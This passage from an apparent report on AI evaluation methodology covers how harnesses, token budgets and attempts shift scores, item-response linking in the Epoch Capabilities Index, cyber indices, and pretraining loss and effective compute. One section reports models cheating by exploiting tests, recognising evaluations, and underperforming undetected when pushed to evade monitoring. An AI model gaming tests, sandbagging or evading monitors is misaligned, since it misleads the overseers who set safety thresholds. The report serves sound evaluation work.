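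Both arguments are sound, and they conflict only when one score is used for both purposes. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to state which kind of claim a test supports. For a controlled comparison, it recommends fixed tasks, scoring and budget, and either one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. For a claim about what a model can do, it recommends the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use.

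### Budgets, attempts, tools and context

A token budget limits how long a model can work on a task. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, it might reach 30 percent, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. This model would cross a 20 percent threshold with the larger budget but not with the smaller one.

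*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six used the same simple harness, which condensed earlier work when the context filled up and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. Each model attempted every task ten times, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right.

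| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

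The small gain on SWE-bench Pro is unsurprising, since the budget less than doubled. On HealthBench, a 625-fold increase in budget made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each one is worth 8.3 points.

Token budgets affect comparisons between generations because newer models often make better use of them. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of their successors. Small budgets also cut off the longest tasks first, because models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. No model that AISI tested completed the TLO attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' 80 percent time horizon in hacking from about 2 hours to about 14. The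 increase also makes the trend for models released over the past year about 60 percent steeper. Two testers who each held their budget constant could therefore disagree about both how capable models are and how fast they are improving if their budgets differed.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched token budgets across a wide range. Testers can make one long run, rather than a separate run for each budget, and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. That run also gives a score for every smaller budget, provided that the model would not have worked differently if told it had fewer tokens.

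More tokens do not always help, even on long tasks. METR (2026) raised Opus 4.5's token limit from 8 million to 32 million in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the model's time horizon barely changed. Testers have to check for each test suite whether scores are still rising at the token limit.

The number of attempts also affects scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models resubmit answers added between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the latter, resubmission added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they were not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking but much less realistic for expert questions. Splitting the same total budget into ten short runs, and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded, helped older models more than newer ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with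 ten short runs than with one long one. A test made up of many short attempts can therefore make progress between generations look smaller.

Tools can change what a test measures. When Astra could run code during the ARC-AGI-3 games, it wrote its own maze solvers and search programs. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and keeps them separate from its comparison with people, who had no such help. Context management can also change how much other settings matter. With the standard harness, lowering Astra's effort from the highest setting to "low" cut its score from 62.7 to 17.5 percent. With OpenAI's context features, the same change lowered its score by less than one point.

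### How much the harness matters

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Among the 11 models that ran in every harness, the choice of model accounted for 95.7 percent of the variation in scores and the choice of harness for 0.4 percent. The remaining 4 percent came from noise and from some harnesses suiting some models better than others. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) similarly found that, across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

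These figures come from comparing very strong models with weak ones, so they are less reassuring for safety decisions, which usually concern models of similar capability. Among the five best models in Koc and colleagues' study, the model accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation and the harness for 16.5 percent, leaving about 18 percent for the interaction between them. *MedicalHarness* (2026) counts interaction as part of the harness's share, which would raise that share to about a third.

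Even the order of the best models depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.7 points in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and trails it by 7.6 in Claude Code. OpenAI suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. It also asks outside evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once, which makes sense because many users will run them that way. But Codex and Claude Code are both poor choices for comparing models from different companies. All three OpenAI models in the study had their lowest scores in Claude Code, although they made well over twice as many tool calls there as on average.

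*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses and found that no harness was best for all of them. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 5 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 for the tenth, the small open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that the better harness also depended on the model in scientific work, with Kimi K3 doing better in Claude Code and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Codex.

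Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their harness. In Yao and colleagues' results, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. But Koc and colleagues found a larger median gap among the five best models (9.9 points) than among all 11 (6.2 points). Developers should not assume that this dependence will fade as models improve.

A harness that raises a model's score on one test may not raise it on another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. When METR measured the same model's time horizon, Claude Code beat METR's simple harness in only 50.7 percent of statistical resamples, about what chance would produce. This may be because Claude Code mainly serves people who check in on its work, whereas the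 model has nobody to talk to during METR's tasks.

### An example with two models and two harnesses

Koc and colleagues' results include Claude Opus 5.5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 in two harnesses, OpenClaw and Claude Code.

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.3% | 45.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 63.0% |

Suppose a developer tested Opus 5.5 in OpenClaw, then changed its harness and tested Fable 5.2 in Claude Code. The score rises from 49.3 to 63.0 percent, or 13.7 points. One way to divide this rise is to change the model first and then the harness:

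(60.0 − 49.3) + (63.0 − 60.0) = 10.7 + 3.0

The other is to change the harness first and then the model:

(45.6 − 49.3) + (63.0 − 45.6) = −3.7 + 17.4

The new model is therefore worth either 10.7 or 17.4 points, and the new harness either helped or did harm. Both calculations are correct. They differ by 6.7 points, which is the interaction between model and harness:

63.0 − 60.0 − 45.6 + 49.3 = 6.7

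If the interaction were zero, the order would make no difference. Averaging the two orders gives 14.05 points for the model and −0.35 for the harness. This is a reasonable convention, but the average hides that the harness helped one model and hurt the other.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole interaction. Pass rates in the study typically varied by about 2 points between attempts, which gives the 6.7 points a standard error of about 2.3. However, of the five harnesses, these are the two in which the models' gains differ most, so the example is an extreme case.

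A rule requiring a full assessment after a 15-point gain would apply to Fable 5.2 in Claude Code but not in OpenClaw. If nobody had run Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the developer could have calculated only the 10.7-point gain in OpenClaw and would have had no sign that the result depended on the harness.

### Refusals, cheating and test recognition

Testers can choose a harness, but they have much less control over how a model approaches a test. A change in behaviour between model generations can distort a comparison just as a change of harness does, even if all the software stays the same.

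Refusals can lower a model's score even if the model is no less capable. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking for refusals and comparing models at similar stages of development. An unfinished model may refuse much less than the released model it is meant to replace.

Cheating usually has the opposite effect. GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours at first, and about 6 hours after METR's reviewers disallowed successes that came from exploiting the tests. If its predecessor had a horizon of 5 hours without cheating, the first figure would meet a trigger set at double that horizon, but the second would not. The cheating rate can also depend on the harness. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its simple harness, and believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often models cheat.

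Newer models are also better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored highest in their family, and OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83.

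Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether recognising it changes what they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made covert misbehaviour more common. This is good evidence that recognition can change how a model behaves, but weaker evidence about capability scores, which the experiments did not measure.

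The most direct threat to those scores is deliberate underperformance. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, although its reasoning showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 52 percent of these runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a later model, could underperform without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. That result doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted. If a new model did hide some of its ability, its gain over the old one would look too small and a trigger could come late. Testers should run the same checks on both generations and investigate any unexpectedly small gain.

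### A rule for reporting

A developer can serve both purposes by reporting three results for each new model:

1. The new model under the same fixed conditions as the old one. This shows the trend and decides relative triggers.
2. The new model at best effort. This decides whether it has reached a capability threshold.
3. The old model with the new harness and budget, where it is still available and works with them.

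These three results and the old model's original score fill all four cells of a table like the one for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The third result also shows whether better elicitation has brought the old model closer to a threshold.

Either result alone should be enough to trigger an obligation. If the best-effort score reaches the threshold, the developer must apply the safeguards, even if the fixed test shows a small gain. If the best-effort score falls short but the gain under fixed conditions is large, the developer must still carry out the full assessment that its relative trigger requires. When scores are still rising at the largest budget, the best-effort result is a lower bound on the model's capability, and OpenAI advises evaluators to say so.

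Testers should choose the best-effort harness using tasks that are not in the final test. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so trying more harnesses on the new model than on the old one would exaggerate its gain. METR picks a harness for each model on a small development set before the main test. This keeps the selection procedure the same across models but lets the harness vary, which is a sensible compromise when no single harness suits every generation. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both its standard harness and the one with the provider's context features, and labels each.

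## Putting different tests on one scale

Testers can hold the harness and budget constant only if they give the old and new models the same test. If the tests differ, testers may still be able to link the scores through other models that took both. School examiners have long used item response models to compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to AI. It treats each benchmark as one large question that a model can get partly right, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

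### The linking formula

The formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both measured in the same units. σ is the logistic function, as in METR's time-horizon formula, so the expected score is 50 percent when capability equals difficulty.

The slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If all of a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a model that can solve one of them needs only a little more capability to solve most. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallow slope. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on its scale, but different slopes.

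| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's steeper curve makes it better at separating two similar models, but only over a narrow range of capability.

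Nobody can observe capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so a computer finds the values that best explain the scores. In Ho and colleagues' version, it starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about five scores for each unknown value. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The formula doesn't use release dates or amounts of computing power, so being newer or bigger does not by itself raise a model's estimated capability.

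Test scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty also leaves the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the size of a unit, as with a temperature scale. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65.

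### A worked example

Suppose two tests, A and B, both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50 percent on A and a new model scores 50 percent on B, so each model's capability equals the difficulty of the test it took. The identical scores don't show which model is better.

A third model took both tests and scored 73 percent on A and 27 percent on B. The logistic function gives 73 percent at one unit above a test's difficulty and 27 percent at one unit below. B is therefore harder than A by

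1 − (−1) = 2 units

and the new model is 2 units ahead of the old one. The old model would score about 12 percent on B, and the new one about 88 percent on A.

If the third model had scored 35 percent on B, it would be only 0.6 units below B's difficulty, and the new model's lead would be about 1.6. An 8-point change in the score of a model that nobody is assessing would therefore reduce the lead by a fifth. Errors of this size are quite possible, since the lead of 2 units has a standard error of about 0.4 if each test has 100 independent questions.

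More linking models make the result more reliable. Suppose a fourth model scores 62 percent on A and 38 percent on B, which implies that B is only about 1 unit harder. The best fit to both linking models is a difference of about 1.5 units. The two models' estimates may differ by chance, or because the third model is unusually good at A's subject.

Estimating the slopes also requires more data. If B's slope were 2, the third model's 27 percent would put it half a unit below B's difficulty, and the lead would be 1.5 instead of 2. The three models have four scores between them, but if the slopes can vary, there are five unknowns even after fixing the zero and one slope, so many different answers would fit the scores perfectly.

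### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this method in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive and which used 41 benchmarks by June 2026. Google DeepMind funded the original research and some of its safety researchers took part, but the index belongs to Epoch AI. Anthropic maintains an internal version, the AECI, whose values are not directly comparable with the ECI's.

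The ECI sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported in the same publication that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place.

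Epoch AI originally calculated a single best-fitting value for each model, but in 2026 switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the switch was made to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly. The published ECI is now the average of the plausible values, with an interval that has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less influence. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent.

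The two reference models' values have no uncertainty because Epoch AI sets them, not because anyone knows the models' abilities exactly. Every other model's interval describes the uncertainty in its position relative to these two.

Comparing two models directly is useful for triggers because overlapping intervals do not show that the models are equal. An evaluator can calculate the share of plausible solutions in which the new model is ahead by the required amount. The same approach works for an absolute threshold. If a model's estimate is 3 points below the threshold and its 90 percent interval extends 5 points either way, there is about a 16 percent chance that the model is already above it. A developer could decide in advance how high this chance must be to require additional safeguards.

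Very small differences in ECI mean little. In early data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 had an ECI of 150.0 at medium effort and 149.6 at high effort, although it scored better at high effort on both mathematics tests listed for it.

### How new data changes old scores

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has tested it again. In the worked example, adding the fourth model's results cut the new model's lead over the old one from 2 units to about 1.5, although neither model was retested.

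Real scores have moved too. Grok 4 was 1.7 points ahead of o3 at high effort in the early ECI data, which had 1,123 scores, but the two were level in Ho and colleagues' set of 1,324 scores. Fable 5.1's published value has been both 164 and 166. Refitting may explain the difference, or Epoch AI may have added results for Fable 5.1 itself.

The reference models can magnify such changes. Suppose new data showed that the underlying distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 was 10 percent larger than Epoch AI had thought, while Fable 5.2's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed the same. The two reference models would remain at 130 and 150, so everything else on the scale would shrink. Fable 5.2 would fall from 174 to

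130 + 44/1.1 = 170

A safeguard required at 172 would then have applied before the update but not after it. This effect is larger for models further beyond the reference models, and frontier models keep moving further beyond them. Epoch AI says it may revisit the reference points as it adds models and benchmarks, which would change the numbers again.

A threshold such as "an ECI of 172" is therefore incomplete without the date of the data and the version of the method. For a relative trigger, the developer should compare the two models' values from the same fit, not a new value with one published a year earlier. The developer could also freeze the benchmarks' estimated difficulties and slopes and use them to place each new model on the old scale. This keeps the threshold from shifting but preserves any errors in those estimates, so the developer would have to update them openly from time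 to time.

### One number for many abilities

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing predicted scores with actual ones, and found that models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. On average, the predictions explained 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71 percent on those with more than 25.

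The remaining errors vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic has focused more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. They also cite an analysis in which a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", explains much of the variation in scores that general capability does not. Models that rank high on this dimension are strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

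These differences are large enough to matter for a threshold. In Epoch AI's early data, o3 and GPT-5 mini, both at high effort, had ECIs of 144.3 and 144.1, but o3 scored 10 percent on FrontierMath and GPT-5 mini scored 20 percent. Among older models, Falcon-180B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had ECIs within half a point of each other, but they scored 54 and 84 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

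Item response models can include several abilities, with a separate weight for each ability on each question. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps by running 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used a statistical model to predict a new AI model's scores on 112 held-out tasks from a few of that AI model's answers. With several abilities and 16 well-chosen questions, the average error was below 7 percentage points, and the predictions were better than those from a version with a single ability. They still kept one general ability that counts towards every question, because their data supported it.

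This is good evidence that a single number leaves out useful information, though the evidence is weaker for today's frontier models, because the main analysis excluded models that reason at length before answering. The method could also help fill in missing baselines, since an old model that is still available would have to answer only a few questions. But an average error of 6 or 7 points on a task is too large for a trigger set at a 10-point gain on that task.

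Putting people on the same scale as models makes the problem clearer. Most people solve nearly all of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on GPQA but poorly on ARC-AGI, so no single ability can explain why people rank higher on one test and these models rank higher on the other.

An extension of the ECI from summer 2026 measures four abilities: abstract problem-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. It ranks nine tiers of people, from the average person to committees of experts, alongside the models. Frontier models ranked above every human tier in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below experts in abstract problem-solving. Including human tiers would make such a scale much easier to use with thresholds stated in human terms.

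However, the extension needs stronger assumptions than the ECI. Scores fill only 6 percent of its table of test-takers and benchmarks, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs gave different sets of abilities. Its creators therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and built in an expectation that each release in a model family improves on the last. That expectation is reasonable in a forecast, but it makes the results unsuitable for a relative trigger because it partly assumes the gain the trigger is meant to detect. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human tiers differently.

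### Whether equal steps are equally large

According to Epoch AI, a rise in score from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the choice of the logistic function. On a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts as one unit under that function, and a rise from 73 to 95 percent counts as about two. Under the cumulative normal curve, another S-shaped curve common in item response models, the second rise would be only 1.7 times as large as the first. The choice of curve therefore affects the size of the gap between two models on a test, but not which model did better.

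The formula also assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. This matters because people design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If they respond to faster progress by making tests that cover a wider range of difficulty, scores on each test may rise no faster than before. The formula can recover the true pace of progress only if the assumed curve fits both old and new tests.

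Percentage changes are meaningless on such a scale because its zero is arbitrary. The ECI rises from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 150 for GPT-5, or 15 percent. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, the same two models score 1.81 and 2.65, a rise of 46 percent. A rule that requires a full assessment after a 20 percent rise would apply on the original scale but not on the ECI. Triggers on the ECI should use a number of points, or a comparison such as "half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5".

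One way to check the scale is to compare it with a separate measure. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62 percent. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in the ECI means exponential growth in the horizon.

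The relationship is too loose to convert a threshold from one measure to the other. Ho and colleagues' conversion formula gives a horizon of about 181 minutes for GPT-5 and about 37 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's estimates on its first suite were 138 minutes for GPT-5 and 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Shared models and sufficiently hard tests

Linking depends on models that have taken several of the same tests. Ho and colleagues' 1,324 scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. This is enough for a good fit overall, but the overlap is uneven. Few people pay to run the newest models on tests that 2024 models had already mastered. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index includes old tests such as GSM8K and WinoGrande, which extend the scale back in time. But linking a 2023 model to a 2026 one still requires models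 and tests from the years between.

Each link in the chain adds error. If each link has a standard error of 0.3 units and the errors are independent, a chain of three links has a standard error of about 0.5. Comparing successive models is therefore usually more reliable than comparing a new model with a baseline fixed years ago. If two groups of models had no tests in common and no chain between them, the scores could not determine their relative positions. The software would still produce estimates of those positions, but they would come from the penalty or the prior assumptions.

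The tests also have to be hard enough for the newest models. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the ECI. A model that scores 50 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath has an estimated ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while one that scores 95 percent has an estimated ECI of 176 ± 4. The estimate is less certain at 95 percent because the logistic curve is flatter there. Its slope at a score *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.0475 at 95 percent, so the same noise in the score produces about five times as much uncertainty in the capability estimate.

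Tests that are too hard also make estimates less reliable. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models score close to zero on them. The first models to do well on such a test may then get capability estimates that are too high until more results correct them.

The Bayesian method models the scatter of scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0 or 100 percent, so Epoch AI changes scores of 100 percent to 99.9 percent before fitting. Tim H showed in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (November 2026) that this seemingly minor choice affects the index.

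Near the top of a logistic curve, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99 percent corresponds to a capability about 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9 percent to about 33 points above it. On a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML, the capabilities corresponding to those two scores are 29 points apart. The effect on a model's ECI is smaller because the estimate also depends on its other scores, but it is greatest for strong models that have saturated many tests.

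A perfect score on a short test is also weaker evidence than 99.9 percent suggests, because an imperfect model can pass every task by luck. If Epoch AI modelled the number of correct answers rather than the percentage, it would not need to alter perfect scores, and a short test would count less than a long one. Until then, anyone who uses the ECI for a threshold should repeat the calculation with perfect scores set to, say, 99 and 99.5 percent, and check whether the conclusion changes.

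### Selective reporting

Developers decide which of their own test results to publish. If a model's results on ten benchmarks implied ECIs scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the developer published only the best five, their average would be nearly 4 points too high. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running many tests itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad scores alike. It can do little about developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

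A safety threshold could reverse the incentive, because a developer that wants to avoid new obligations would gain from withholding its best results. An average of the five worst results would be nearly 4 points too low. The published interval would not reveal either bias, because it reflects only the reported scores. A framework that relies on an index should therefore name the benchmarks in advance and require the developer to report all of them.

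The choice of weights can also affect the result. Because the method works with whole benchmarks, splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. An index built from ten coding tests and two biology tests would mostly reflect coding.

### A general index and a specific danger

Safety thresholds usually concern one danger, such as hacking or biological weapons, whereas the ECI averages over many abilities. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra then had an ECI of 166 and Fable 5.1 had 164. On an index made only from software engineering tests, Astra had 164 and Fable 5.1 had 167. If a threshold for AI research depended mainly on software skill, the ECI would wrongly place Astra closer to it than Fable 5.1.

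Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may have a low ECI even if they are very capable in their field. This is the most worrying kind of error for safety, because a model trained mainly for biology could be the best available at designing pathogens and still have an unremarkable ECI.

Epoch AI has therefore built separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It puts them on the same scale as the ECI, so a model with a mathematics index of 160 and an ECI of 155 is as good at mathematics as a typical model with an ECI of 160. To get an index for a field, a model needs scores between 5 and 95 percent on at least two of that field's benchmarks. A field's index is more relevant to a threshold than the ECI, but it is usually less precise because it can be based on as few as two benchmarks.

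Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used the cybersecurity index to settle a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, while sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

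The sceptics were misled partly by saturation: Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym, two of the tests people had used to compare the models, so its lead could hardly show. The lead was clear on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which are newer and harder. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. The index treats the two versions as separate models.

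Epoch AI had to make several adjustments before it could combine the tests:

- It treated each of AISI's four difficulty levels as a separate benchmark, so that an average over all levels would not hide differences at the top.
- OpenAI had rebuilt one of its hacking tests between o3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI entered the old and new versions as different benchmarks and let the other tests link them.
- ExploitGym includes flaws that nobody can exploit in the required way. Its makers estimated that 60 to 70 percent are exploitable, so Epoch AI treated a raw score of 65 percent as perfect. Any maximum from 50 percent upwards gave similar results.
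- Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, when no other model had completed it at all. Epoch AI could not include this result because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed, which the index uses.

The last of these omissions probably made Mythos Preview look slightly weaker than it was. The tests also differ in how many attempts they allow, from one to sixteen. This doesn't distort the comparison if every model gets the same number of attempts on a given test, because the test's estimated difficulty accounts for that number.

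Even a specialised index can be too broad. Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw, but an attacker also has to find one. No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code, so Epoch AI turned to other evidence. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262 percent above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but was unsure how much better it was at finding them.

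A developer could turn the better-supported half of this result into a threshold, for example by requiring certain safeguards for any model at least as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. The new model and the reference model should take several of the same unsaturated tests, and the developer should calculate both values in one fit. The general index is still useful as an easy first check. If a new model rises by a set number of points on either the general or the specialised index, the developer should run the full assessment for that danger. A small rise on both would not rule out danger from an ability that neither measures. Before a developer could set a similar threshold for finding flaws, someone would have to build a test hard enough to separate the best models.

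## Pretraining loss and effective compute as measures without test questions

Linking works only if someone keeps building tests hard enough to separate the best models. Some researchers therefore propose tracking models by how well they predict text. A developer can measure this on any text the model has not seen, without writing tasks, paying human test-takers or building a harness. The developer can use the same text for a weak model from 2022 and its newest model, and neither will score zero or full marks.

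### From probabilities to perplexity

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which the developer then trains further, largely by reinforcement learning (RL), a method that rewards the model for good answers. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text. To calculate it, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, testers look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

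*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

Cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity are other names for *L*. Perplexity is its exponential:

perplexity = e^*L*

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent to the three tokens that came next. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

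Loss on real text has a floor above zero, because some of the text is unpredictable. On a list of fair die rolls, for example, even the best predictor has an average loss of ln 6, or about 1.79, per roll. A very strong model could come close to the floor, but nobody knows where it lies for ordinary prose or code. OpenAI's models have recently been improving faster, with no sign of slowing down near a floor.

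### Effective compute

A related measure converts loss into an amount of computation. Developers can easily count the arithmetic operations in a training run, but the count understates progress because training methods keep getting more efficient. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that these included models that had advanced the frontier.

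Effective compute adjusts for such gains. It is the amount of computation that a fixed, older training method would have needed to produce an equally good model. To estimate it, a developer trains a series of small models with the old method, using different amounts of compute *C*, and fits a curve to their losses. A common choice is

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *E* is the floor, and *A* and *α* describe how fast loss falls as compute grows. The developer then measures the new model's loss on the same text and solves for the compute that the old method would have needed:

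effective compute = (*A*/(*L* − *E*))^(1/*α*)

Suppose *E* and *A* are both 0.5 and *α* is 0.1, so that one unit of compute gives the old method a loss of 1.0. A new model with a loss of 0.90 has an effective compute of (0.5/0.4)^10, or about 9.3 units. If its training run actually used 3 units, better methods account for the remaining factor of 3.1.

Small errors in the loss cause large errors in effective compute. If the loss were 0.91 instead of 0.90, effective compute would be 7.3 units. The developer also has to extend the curve well beyond the small models it trained, since nobody would pay to train a frontier model with an outdated method. Anthropic once required new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which in this example corresponds to a fall in loss of only 0.065. Effective compute is calculated from the loss, so it leaves out any gain that the loss does not reflect.

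### Pachocki's argument for common limits

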